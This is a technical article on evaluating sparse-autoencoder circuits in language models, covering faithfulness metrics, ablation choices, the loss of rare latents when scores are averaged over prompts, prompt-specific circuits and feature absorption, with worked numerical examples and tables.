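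One can also run a version of these tests on an SAE before selecting any latents. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) did this on the task with Mary and John in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They replaced activations with the SAE's reconstructions to test whether the reconstructions are sufficient, and removed the reconstructions from the activations to test whether they are necessary. SAEs trained on general web text did notably worse than SAEs trained on the task's own prompts, and both did worse than directions computed from labels for the two names and their order. An SAE that does badly on these tests will usually limit any circuit made only of its latents, however well one selects them.

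### Scores on subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested circuits of many sizes on four kinds of sentence, in which the verb came directly after the subject, inside a relative clause, after a relative clause, or after a prepositional phrase. The earlier comparison of fewer than 100 nodes with about 1,500 neurons is an average over all four. The scores are lower without the SAE error nodes.

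The two pathways that Marks and colleagues describe come from the 86-node circuit they labelled by hand, which had a faithfulness of only 0.21. This is consistent with the better average, which covers four kinds of sentence and can hide one on which small circuits do badly.

The complement scores looked better. Ablating only a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance, even with every error node left in place, while hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect. As in the invented model that needs both latents, this shows that those few nodes are necessary for agreement, but it isn't evidence that the circuit contains the other nodes the model needs.

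These results are out of date as a comparison between latents and neurons, because Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for nearly the full performance of Llama 3.1 8B. They used 300 pairs of sentences per task to select nodes and 40 other pairs to test the circuits. The 200 neurons also had a complement score close to 0, which means that little of the performance remained without them. Their attribution method, relevance patching, also slightly improved circuits built from latents of the MLP outputs, but not circuits built from latents of the residual stream.

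The study doesn't show how Pythia-70M would have scored under the same treatment. Llama 3.1 8B is over 100 times larger, and its SAEs had 8 latents per dimension, compared with 64 for Pythia-70M. Arora and colleagues also suggest that newer MLP designs may encourage sparser neuron activity. Their results for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters are in the same direction as those for Llama, so the result is less likely to depend on one model or one set of SAEs.

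All these scores come from ablating nodes, which leaves every connection between the surviving nodes in place. A published circuit usually shows far fewer connections. Arora and colleagues tested the effect of removing connections separately, starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. They needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. A diagram with a few dozen arrows may therefore leave out most of the connections that its nodes rely on, and a test of nodes alone won't reveal the omission. Arora and colleagues also say that, even without considering edges, a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

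### Latents that lower the score

Some parts of a model make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of "Mary" in the example above. They speculate that these "negative name mover heads" make the model less confident in its prediction, which reduces its training loss when it is wrong.

Leaving out parts that lower the metric improves a circuit's performance. Suppose five latents each add 1 to the metric and a sixth subtracts 1, so that the full model scores 4 and the empty circuit 0. A circuit of the five helpful latents has a faithfulness of $5/4 = 1.25$. Removing one of the five lowers the faithfulness to $4/4 = 1$, which looks perfect although two of the six latents are missing. A faithfulness above 1 is thus a sign that something is missing, and a score of exactly 1 can result from two omissions that offset each other.

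Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, warn that automated searches may omit components that lower performance. Some of their own circuits score above 1, though these consist of attention heads, with activations from a corrupted prompt replacing those of the removed heads. In one task, GPT-2 Large had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1873 to 18" with a later year. A pruning method kept 186 of the model's heads, which reached 106.9 percent of the full model's performance. The likely explanation is that pruning removed suppressing heads, but Andersen and colleagues don't trace the excess to particular heads.

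Whether a circuit includes suppressing latents depends on how the filter treats the sign of their scores. Marks and colleagues use a threshold that ignores sign. In a case study on state capitals, Arora and colleagues trace back from a total logit value and keep neurons whose score is at least 0.5 percent of it. As they state the rule, it excludes any neuron with a negative score when the total is positive, however large the neuron's effect.

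The same offsetting can happen across prompts, because faithfulness is computed from averages. For example, if the metric on two prompts is 4 and 4 for the full model, 6 and 2 for the circuit, and 0 and 0 for an empty circuit, faithfulness is 1 even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt.

### The choice of ablation changes the score

Suppose one latent has the same activation on every prompt and always adds 2 to the metric. A second latent's activation varies with the prompt. It also adds 2 at its real value, but adds nothing when set to its average or to zero. The circuit contains only the second latent.

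| Ablation | Full model | Circuit | Empty circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Zero | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Mean ablation replaces each latent outside the circuit with its average activation. A latent that is constant across the prompts therefore keeps contributing, and the test doesn't reveal that the circuit lacks it. For example, selection using singular-plural pairs never picks the noun latent from the earlier examples, and a mean-ablation test on the same prompts doesn't detect that it is missing.

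Zero ablation does penalise the omission, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a node's average output as a constant. They instead used averages computed on sentences with three different names. In the sentences about Mary and John, one name always occurs twice, so an average over such sentences would still carry the information that a name is repeated, which helps with the task. Using three different names keeps the grammar the same but removes the repetition, so a circuit without the heads that detect it can no longer get that information from the stand-in values.

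An SAE circuit's faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing the stand-in values used in the ablation and the prompts they came from. One circuit may score 0.7 and another 0.9 only because the stand-in values in the second test carried more information about the task.

### A circuit that works differently from the model

Even a circuit with a good score may do the task differently from the full model. The risk is greatest when a search procedure chooses the circuit for its performance, as in research on weight-sparse transformers. Training leaves only a small fraction of these models' weights nonzero, and a pruning algorithm then looks for a small set of nodes that still has a low loss on one task. The resulting circuits look easy to interpret, but a researcher who replicated the method found that they often didn't match what the models compute.

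In one task, the prompt contains a name and the model has to continue with "he" or "she". About 10 nodes were enough. The researcher then changed the right answers to nonsense, "is" for male names and "when" for female ones, and pruned the model again. This left about 30 nodes that gave the nonsense answers more than 95 percent of the time. The model had no reason to learn such a rule in training, so the pruning must have created the behaviour by choosing which nodes to remove. The nonsense task needed three times as many nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but 30 is still very few.

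A circuit for the real pronoun task lacked a step that the model uses. In the full model, one attention head attends from the last token back to the name. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every token, because pruning had removed the nodes that control where it attends. The circuit still worked because the nodes it kept were active almost only on names, so the head still received mostly information from names.

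Another task shows how such a circuit can fail on new prompts. A sentence mentions two people, and the model has to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. In every prompt used for pruning, one person was male and the other female, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the pronoun that doesn't fit the second person. This shortcut gives the wrong answer when both people have the same gender, but the full model was right on 81 percent of those prompts. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached a low loss, and many of these produced circuits that got nearly all the same-gender prompts wrong.

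Part of the problem was the normalisation layers, which rescale the residual stream to a standard size. Pruning makes the stream smaller, so the last normalisation layer enlarges it more. A few nodes that each contribute a little to the right answer then look much stronger than they were in the full model. Holding the scaling factors at their original values made the circuits much larger for the same loss, but it didn't solve the problem. Circuits from the larger of two models then did better on same-gender prompts, while those from the smaller model did worse.

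The researcher also ranked nodes by how much ablating each one in the full model raised the loss, and checked how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit examined left out a lot of these nodes. But many of those left out were active on almost every input and may only have kept activations in their normal range. A circuit can reasonably omit such nodes, as long as nobody presents it as a full account of what the model needs.

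SAE circuits are probably less prone to this problem, because thresholding attribution scores doesn't directly optimise the circuit's performance. Researchers still do some selection when they try several settings and keep the circuit that performs best for its size. For example, Andersen and colleagues searched over settings and, where possible, kept the smallest circuit that restored at least 75 percent of the model's performance.

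Researchers who split a model's weights into components have found similar failures and use a stricter test. They ablate random combinations of nodes outside the circuit, or combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible, instead of ablating all the outside nodes at once. In the cancelling model above, ablating E and keeping D raises the metric from 4 to 6, which reveals the effects of both. The search for damaging combinations needs limits, because it could break even a good circuit by exploiting noise if it chose a separate combination for every prompt. One solution is to require the same combination for a whole batch of prompts.

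### What an incomplete circuit is good for

An incomplete circuit can still be useful for changing a model. Marks and colleagues show this with SHIFT, a method for removing a classifier's reliance on information it shouldn't use. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting only gender.

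They then computed a circuit for the classifier's accuracy on this data, with zero as the stand-in, and got 67 latents. They read the texts on which each latent was active, checked which words it promoted, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession. Some of these promoted language associated with women in biographies of women. They set the 55 to zero and tested the classifier on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives the percentage of predictions that matched each person's profession and the percentage that matched their gender. On balanced data, a classifier that ignores gender should match it about 50 percent of the time. The last column is the lowest accuracy on profession among the four groups.

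| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 latents removed by hand | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then trained further | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents removed using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Removing the latents by hand worked as well overall as removing the 55 latents in the circuit that had the largest effect on gender accuracy. Finding those 55 requires labelled, balanced data. The further training used the original data, where gender still predicted the answer perfectly, so the classifier could have learned to use any gender information that remained. Instead, its match with gender fell from 54.0 to 52.0 percent, which suggests that the removed latents carried most of the gender information it could easily use.

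Circuits of neurons can be useful in the same way, even when most of their neurons are set aside. Arora and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups. Suppressing the group for Texas made the model name the capital of another state. One neuron associated with naming capitals was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of their 50 questions.

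The SHIFT experiment is evidence that the 55 latents together had a large effect on the classifier's predictions, that most of this effect had to do with gender, and that removing them makes the classifier better at identifying professions. It doesn't show that each of the 55 contributed, because Marks and colleagues removed them as a group.

This result doesn't show that the classifier no longer uses gender. The classifier's predictions still matched gender 54.0 percent of the time, slightly more than chance, and the remaining signal could come from latents below the threshold, from the error nodes or from the 12 latents that Marks and colleagues kept. They could check this because they had gender labels, but they designed SHIFT for cases in which nobody knows the unwanted signal in advance. In those cases, a signal whose latents all fell below the threshold would stay in the classifier,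 and researchers would have no labels to detect it with.

A latent's absence from a circuit is similarly poor evidence that the model doesn't use what the latent represents. For instance, of the six interventions, only changing the group of neurons for the general idea of a state left Llama's top answer the same, but the model may still rely on that idea through neurons outside the group. Shi and colleagues rank claims about what a network represents, from presence in the activations up to an explanation of the computation, and require an intervention for claims near the top. But intervening on the circuit doesn't test the claim that a model does not use something, because that claim is about everything outside the circuit. Changing the input would be a better test. If swapping the gendered words in each biography didn't change the predictions, that would be evidence that the classifier ignores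 those words, whichever latents the circuit contains.

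## Averaging over prompts and the "starts with E" experiment

Researchers usually select latents for a task circuit by averaging each latent's score over many prompts. Suppose one latent changes the metric by 5 on one prompt in a thousand, enough to decide the model's answer there, and has no effect on the other 999. Its average effect is 0.005. Marks and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 for their 86-node agreement circuit, which is 20 times this latent's average effect, so the latent would be left out.

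A latent that has an effect of size $e$ on a share $p$ of the prompts, and none on the rest, passes a threshold $T$ only if $pe > T$. With $e = 5$ and $T = 0.1$, it must have that effect on more than 2 percent of the prompts. A latent that changes the metric by 0.15 on every prompt passes, even if it never changes an answer.

Averages also lose latents whose effects have opposite signs. Take the sentences "The teacher near the cars" and "The teachers near the cars", and let the metric be the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. A latent that is active on "cars" and adds 2 to the logit of "are" raises the metric by 2 when the subject is plural and lowers it by 2 when the subject is singular. If the dataset has equal numbers of both, the average is 0, even though the latent affects every prompt and may explain the model's mistakes on the singular ones. (Using "are" minus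 "is" as the metric throughout would avoid this particular cancellation, because the effect would be $+2$ on both sentences.)

The table compares three ways of combining a latent's effects over 1,000 prompts.

| Effects of the latent | Mean | Mean of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 on every prompt | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 5 on one prompt, 0 elsewhere | 0.005 | 0.005 | 5 |
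| +2 on half, −2 on half | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Marks and colleagues average the scores before taking the absolute value, so their rule uses the "Mean" column. Taking absolute values first would keep the latent with mixed signs but not the rare one. Selecting by the largest value would keep both, but it would also keep any latent with one badly estimated score.

### The experiment

An experiment from April 2025 suggests that averaging could hide important latents on a sizeable minority of prompts. In its spelling task, each prompt gives solved examples such as "Mirth has the first letter: M", then ends with an unsolved line such as "Elephant has the first letter:" for the model to complete. The word in the unsolved line always starts with E, so the right answer is always " E".

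The model was Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers. The experimenters used an SAE with about 16,000 latents for the residual stream at layer 5, from an openly released collection called Gemma Scope. Their metric was the logit of " E" minus the average logit of the other 25 letters:

$$m = z_{\text{E}} - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{\ell \neq \text{E}} z_\ell.$$

The "starts with E" experiment uses a difference of logits to pick out the latents that favour E over other letters, rather than those that make the model answer with a letter at all.

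They scored each latent by its activation times its gradient, $y_i\,\partial m/\partial y_i$, which is the first-order score for single prompts with the sign reversed. A positive score therefore means the latent pushes toward " E".

Averaged over 5,000 prompts, latents 16070 and 13484 scored about ten times higher than any other. The experimenters reasoned that a sparse circuit for this task would keep those two and set all the others to their averages. They then checked each prompt and counted a failure whenever neither latent had the highest score. About 20 percent of the prompts, or roughly 1,000, were failures. One of these prompts contained the token "Env".

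The experimenters compared decoder directions to find out whether the latents that ranked first on these prompts resemble the main pair. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. For each failure, they computed the top-ranked latent's similarity to each latent in the main pair and took the larger value. This value exceeded 0.025 in only 6 percent of failures, while it did so for nearly a quarter of all the latents in the SAE. They concluded that SAE circuits may have entirely different, orthogonal computational pathways.

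### What the failure count measures

The experimenters didn't build the two-latent circuit or ablate any latent, so the 20 percent counts rankings, not prompts on which a circuit gave the wrong answer. The rankings come from gradient estimates, which can be far off for individual latents.

Even exact scores would leave the question open. Suppose that on one prompt the leading latent contributes 1.2 to the metric, latent 16070 contributes 1.1 and latent 13484 contributes 0.9. This counts as a failure, but the main pair contributes 2.0 together, which may well be enough for the right answer. A prompt where the leading latent contributes 3 and the main pair contributes nothing also counts as a failure, but there a circuit of only those two latents would contribute nothing. Checking the activations would be a quick way to separate the two cases. If both main latents are at zero on a prompt, they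 can't be supplying the information that the word starts with E.

The count could also be too low. A main latent that contributes 1.0 may rank first on a prompt where ten other latents contribute 0.9 each. The experimenters would count that prompt as a success, even though the circuit would lose most of the effect.

The average scores give some evidence about how the failures are distributed. If a single latent had the largest effect on all the failure prompts, and that effect was about as large as the main latents' average, its average over the whole dataset would be about 0.2 of theirs. The highest average among the remaining latents was only about 0.1 of theirs. So either many different latents each have the largest effect on a few failure prompts, or the largest effects on those prompts are fairly small. The first would be the rare-latent problem in a realistic setting, while the second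 would mean that the circuit may not be missing much.

### What the cosine similarities show

A rough calculation, which is not part of the experiment, puts the threshold of 0.025 in perspective. According to the model details in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, vectors in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries. The cosine similarity of two random directions in a space of that size has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of

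$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2304}} = \frac{1}{48} \approx 0.021.$$

The threshold of 0.025 is thus only 1.2 standard deviations above zero. A random direction exceeds it with one given latent about 11.5 percent of the time, and with at least one of two latents about $1 - 0.885^2 = 22$ percent of the time, which is close to the experimenters' baseline of nearly a quarter. A typical latent in the SAE is therefore about as unrelated to the main pair as a random direction, and exceeding the threshold is hardly a sign of resemblance.

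The 6 percent is still clearly below the 22 percent baseline, but the baseline is a share of latents and the 6 percent is a share of prompts. If a few latents lead on most of the failure prompts, those few largely determine the 6 percent. The measure also seems to keep the sign of the similarity, since with absolute values random directions would exceed the threshold about 41 percent of the time. If it does, a leading latent with a similarity of −0.3 to both main latents would count as below the threshold, although it is far from perpendicular to them.

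Latents with perpendicular decoder directions can also have the same effect. In a two-dimensional toy case, if the gradient of the metric is $(1, 1)$ and two latents have decoder directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, their cosine similarity is 0, but each raises the metric by 1 per unit of activation, and later layers may treat them identically. The similarities are therefore weak evidence for separate pathways. They also don't distinguish between the experimenters' two explanations, back-up latents and a form of feature absorption.

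### An ablation that would decide it

An ablation could test whether the main pair, latents 16070 and 13484, is enough on the failure prompts. It would keep the pair and the SAE error at their real values, set every other latent at layer 5 to its average, and check on each prompt whether " E" still has the highest logit of the 26 letters. The next step would be to restore the latent that led on that prompt. If the answer is correct only after that latent is restored, the circuit was missing a latent it needed.

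Two controls are necessary. Restoring a different latent with a similar activation would show whether the improvement depends on the leading latent or whether any extra activity helps. Running the same ablation on the other 80 percent of prompts would show how much damage comes just from replacing some 16,000 latents, including those that help the model read the solved examples.

Researchers would have to report the results prompt by prompt, because faithfulness is an average too. If the circuit matched the full model on 80 percent of the prompts and did no better than the empty circuit on the rest, its faithfulness would be 0.8, assuming the full model's metric is about the same on all of them. Many researchers would accept that score. Under the same assumption, leaving out the latent that determines the model's answer on one prompt in a thousand would lower the score by at most 0.001.

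### How much latents vary between prompts

Gemma 2 2B also uses different latents on different prompts in other tasks. An appendix to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats the paper's experiments on this model, using a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents for each of the 26 layers. Each prompt's circuit is the top 10 percent of the latents that receive a nonzero score on that prompt, and a half-of-prompts vote again selects the task circuit. The study measures reuse, the average share of a prompt's own circuit that is also in the task circuit. If a prompt's circuit has 2,000 latents and 340 of them are in the task circuit, reuse on that prompt is 17 percent.

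| Task | Reuse of latents |
|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 41% |
| Multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage | 29% |
| Completing a sentence with the right one of two names | 22% |
| Evaluating Boolean expressions; two sets of science exam questions | 2–5% |

Reuse averaged 17.3 percent for latents and 9.4 percent for neurons over the six tasks, while circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks reached at least 91 percent on every task. When a latent had to be selected on three quarters of the prompts, reuse was no higher than 8.4 percent on any task. SAEs with about 65,000 latents gave the same figures for names and colours and only slightly lower ones for addition, although larger SAEs tend to split one latent into several more specific ones, which could lower reuse.

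The vote discards most of the latents in each prompt's circuit. Between 10,700 and 31,100 latents receive a score on each prompt, so the top 10 percent includes at least a thousand, but the task circuits averaged only 226 latents.

Some of the discarded latents matter a lot. For the sentences with two names, the task circuit had 256 latents, and ablating all of them left the model's accuracy at 100 percent. Ablating each prompt's own top 10 percent lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. The study concludes that the shared latents encode the sentence template and that those that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. This is plausible, since "Mary" and "Kelly" presumably need different latents. But each prompt's own set is at least four times as large as the shared set, so some of the extra damage may come from removing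 more latents.

Task circuits did better on addition, colours and the science questions, where ablating the shared latents reduced accuracy more than ablating an equally large random set. The difference was 57 to 75 percent of the model's normal accuracy. A circuit can therefore contain latents that the task depends on and still cover only a few percent of the latents selected on a typical prompt.

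### Prompts that need different information

Latents vary more than attention heads partly because one head can carry different information on different prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt in the task with two names. Its method, ACC++, starts from the components that promote the right answer. For each attention head it reaches, it looks for the signals (directions that particular earlier components write to the residual stream) that make the head attend where it does.

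In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups depending on whether the correct name came first or second in the sentence. Both groups use the same head to copy the name to the output, but the head receives different signals. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the main signal marks "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. When the correct name comes first, this signal doesn't help, and the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by the wording of the sentence instead. A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, so they are suggestive at best, but the grouping doesn't depend on them.

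This difference would show up in a circuit of finer units but not in a circuit of heads, which would look the same for both name orders. However, averaging over equal numbers of both orders would halve the score of every unit that the model uses for only one order.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a similar split in subject-verb agreement. They computed a circuit of edges between heads and MLP blocks for each of 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates formed two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost no shared edges across groups. In one case, they tried to push the model toward plural verbs by patching a circuit found on another prompt, but the model moved toward singular verbs instead. So the same edges can have opposite effects on two prompts, and these effects can cancel when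 averaged.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. Training models to have few nonzero weights didn't solve the problem. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in these models, but in part of the comparison, the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a similar amount. The extra overlap may therefore come from units with several functions.

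### When averaging keeps both mechanisms

Averaging doesn't always lose a mechanism that only some prompts use. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed prompts from two unrelated tasks and computed a single circuit of edges from the average scores. In one mixture, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to add numbers on half of the prompts and recall what was in a box on the other half, as in "The rose is in box C. Box C contains the". The table gives faithfulness on new prompts from each task.

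| Prompts used to find the circuit | Addition | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's own circuit is nearly useless for the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Of its edges, 55 percent are shared with only the boxes circuit, 15 percent with only the addition circuit, and 28 percent with both. Averaging kept two separate mechanisms in one circuit, and the faithfulness score does not show this.

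Rai and colleagues' circuits had plenty of room for both, because they kept the top 5 percent of edges, or some 50,000 in a model with about a million. A circuit of two latents, or even 86, has much less room. Rai and colleagues also varied the proportions in steps of 10 percent. In GPT-2, the mixed circuit was 88 percent as faithful on sentences with two names as a dedicated circuit when those sentences made up 30 percent of the data, and equally faithful at 40 percent. These experiments didn't test proportions as small as one prompt in a thousand. Rai and colleagues expect that averaging may only partly recover a mechanism that the model uses on a small subset of prompts.

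An equal share isn't always enough either. With attribution patching instead of integrated gradients, the half-and-half circuit for addition and boxes scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on boxes.

### Many circuits, one mechanism

Makou and colleagues argue that their 75 circuits perform the same computation even though their edges differ, so an edge missing from one circuit may not matter. They used a copying task, in which the model has to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, and drew the tokens from four bands based on how common they are in the training data.

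The circuits for the four bands looked different, and rare tokens gave larger circuits. But the edges specific to one band's circuit also helped on the other bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches within one band gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues infer that several routes through a model can perform the same function, and that which of them the search keeps depends on small accidents. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In the six models where the rules used separate components, the tests detected the separation.

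Rai and colleagues applied a similar transfer test to variants of one task, such as two names versus three, or a question about the first box versus the eighth. For each of 136 pairs, they checked whether each variant's circuit did about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the last box.

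The two studies agree where they overlap. All nine of Rai and colleagues' circuit pairs from a task with repeated sequences transferred in both directions, as one would expect from the copying results. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred all came from the tasks with names and boxes. Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms therefore depends on the task, and comparing their edges isn't enough to tell without a transfer test.

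The reassuring reading is harder to apply to latents. Makou and colleagues didn't test specialisation inside components, where latents are. Routes between heads can be interchangeable because all are available on every prompt, but a latent that is inactive on a prompt can't replace another latent on that prompt.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) takes a position in between. It studies graphs that explain the output of a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment. Over 100 prompts, the graphs differed at the periphery, but the latents that best predicted the probe's output, which the paper calls a shared core, appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random latent. This ratio doesn't show how complete the core is on any one prompt. If a random latent appeared in 1 percent of the graphs, a core latent 21 times as common would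 still be missing from 79 percent of them.

### Circuits for single prompts

The obvious remedy is to find a circuit for each input instead of averaging over prompts. *Query Circuits* (2025) distinguishes a capability circuit, which describes how a model performs a skill in general, from a query circuit, which describes how it answers one particular input. A query circuit can include a latent that matters only on that input. Attribution graphs are also query circuits.

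However, *Query Circuits* reports that the usual methods for finding capability circuits work poorly on a single input. One likely reason is that averaging also removes noise. If a latent's score has a random error of 0.5 on each prompt, the error of the average over 1,000 independent prompts is $0.5/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.016$. A threshold of 0.1 would therefore work for the average but not for a single prompt's score.

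A circuit is also harder to test on a single prompt. Wu and colleagues describe a prompt on which a 31-edge circuit had an unfaithfulness (the distance of the faithfulness score from 1) of 0.27 and a larger circuit had one of about 80. They attribute such extreme values mostly to the score's denominator, the change in the full model's metric between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Suppose this change is 0.01 on one prompt and the circuit gives 0.21, so faithfulness is 21. On another prompt, the model's change is 0.80 and the circuit gives 0.60, so faithfulness is 0.75. The circuit is off by 0.20 in both cases. For single prompts, it makes sense to report this difference as well as the ratio.

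The circuits can be small. Those that Franco and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for the task with two names averaged 85 nodes and 154 edges. But each prompt produces its own graph, and someone still has to work out what the graphs have in common.

### Unions and groups

Another option is to keep every latent that is selected on at least one prompt, as Chen and colleagues do for their list of latents to label. If each prompt's circuit contains 20 latents shared by all prompts and 30 others, the union over 1,000 prompts has up to 30,020 latents. In the "starts with E" experiment, adding the leading latent of every failure prompt to the main pair could increase the circuit from 2 latents to about 1,000, or to far fewer if many of those prompts share a leading latent.

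A union can also include irrelevant latents by mistake. Suppose an irrelevant latent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the threshold on any one prompt. Over 5,000 independent prompts, the probability that it passes at least once is $1 - 0.999^{5000}$, or more than 99 percent. Requiring at least ten passes would lower this to about 3 percent, but it would also exclude a latent that determines the output on only nine prompts. Even without errors, a union doesn't show which of its latents the model uses on a given prompt.

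Grouping the prompts is a compromise between computing one circuit for all of them and computing a separate circuit for each. For each prompt, Rai and colleagues mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 percent of the total edge score. They compress these marks to 20 numbers per prompt, use a standard clustering algorithm to group similar prompts, and compute one circuit per group. Franco and colleagues group their circuits by similarity and pick the most typical circuit to represent each group.

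When Rai and colleagues grouped prompts from different tasks, no group mixed tasks. Within a task, the results were less clear. Of the seven pairs of variants in which neither circuit had transferred, grouping produced circuits that clearly specialised in one variant or the other in four. Splitting the prompts at random gave a visible boundary in two. For the other pairs, the groups weren't consistently better than random ones. Within tasks, the researchers also had to set the number of groups to the known number of variants, because the automatic choice produced too many.

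Grouping prompts relies on the same attribution scores as selecting latents, so errors in those scores affect both. It also leaves open how to assign a new prompt to a group. Grouping works best when many prompts share a mechanism. In the "starts with E" experiment, the latents that rank highest on the failure prompts may each be specific to a few words. If so, separating them would take nearly one group for each set of words, and each group would have few prompts to average over.

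## Feature absorption: when a specific latent takes over

A latent that responds to a single word can matter for a general task because of how SAEs are trained. If an SAE has a latent for "short", that latent can also represent the fact that the word starts with S, while the "starts with S" latent stays inactive on that word. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this feature absorption and found it in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of openly released ones. The spelling task in the "starts with E" experiment comes from their paper.

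### Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as perpendicular directions $g$ and $s$, each of length 1. Its activation is $g + s$ on "short" and $g$ on other words that start with S. Chanin and colleagues describe a range of SAEs, indexed by $\delta$ from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), that all reconstruct both activations perfectly.

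| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Activation on other S words | Activation on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | $g - \delta s$ | $g$ | 1 | $1 - \delta$ |
| Specific | $s$ | $s + \delta g$ | 0 | 1 |

On "short", the reconstruction is $(1-\delta)g + (s + \delta g) = g + s$, whatever the value of $\delta$. The sum of the activations falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises. If "short" makes up a share $p_{11}$ of the inputs and other S words a share $p_{10}$, the average sum is

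$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}.$$

Absorption lowers the penalty without raising the reconstruction error, so any penalty on the sum of activations pushes $\delta$ toward 1. Many SAEs fix the length of each decoder direction at 1, which makes the reduction smaller because the specific latent's activation must grow to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. Full absorption then gives a sum of 1.41 instead of 1, which is still less than the sum of 2 without absorption.

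A penalty on the number of active latents favors absorption only when the general latent is completely off. In a TopK SAE, turning off the general latent frees one of the $k$ places for another latent, which can reduce the error. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active latents per input across a batch, not the number for each input.

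*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for something close to the reverse, in which an SAE keeps a latent for fruit and loses the separate ones for apples, bananas and pears. This does increase the error. Dropping $k$ active specific latents, each responsible for a part of the activation with size $\alpha$, adds $\alpha^2 k$ to the squared error, while using one general latent instead saves $k - 1$ active latents. The change pays off only when the penalty $\lambda$ exceeds

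$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $k = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.375. The absorption of "starts with S" into "short" has no such threshold.

### A toy model with four properties

Chanin and colleagues checked that training finds this solution. They created artificial activations from four properties, numbered 0 to 3, whose directions were perpendicular to one another in a 50-dimensional space. Property 0 was present in 25 percent of the inputs and the others in 5 percent each. An SAE with four latents recovered all four properties perfectly when they occurred independently.

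They then let property 1 occur only together with property 0, as "short" occurs only together with "starts with S", and left its overall frequency at 5 percent. The new SAE learned this:

| Latent | Active when the input has | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | property 0 without property 1 | property 0 |
| 1 | property 1 | property 0 + property 1 |
| 2 | property 3 | property 3 |
| 3 | property 2 | property 2 |

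Latent 0 has the right decoder direction, but its encoder has learned an exception. On average, 0.25 latents for properties 0 and 1 are active per input, compared with 0.30 without absorption. Absorption does not affect the two unrelated properties.

In a real model, the strength of a property varies. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of property 0, absorption became partial:

| Property 0 | Property 1 | Latent for property 0 | Latent for property 1 |
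|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These numbers are consistent with a specific latent that always supplies about 0.78 of property 0 and a general latent that adds whatever is missing. At a strength of 0.75 nothing is missing, so the general latent is off. Absorption can also happen when property 1 doesn't always imply property 0. When property 1 occurred without property 0 in 5 percent of cases, the general latent's activation still fell from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs with both.

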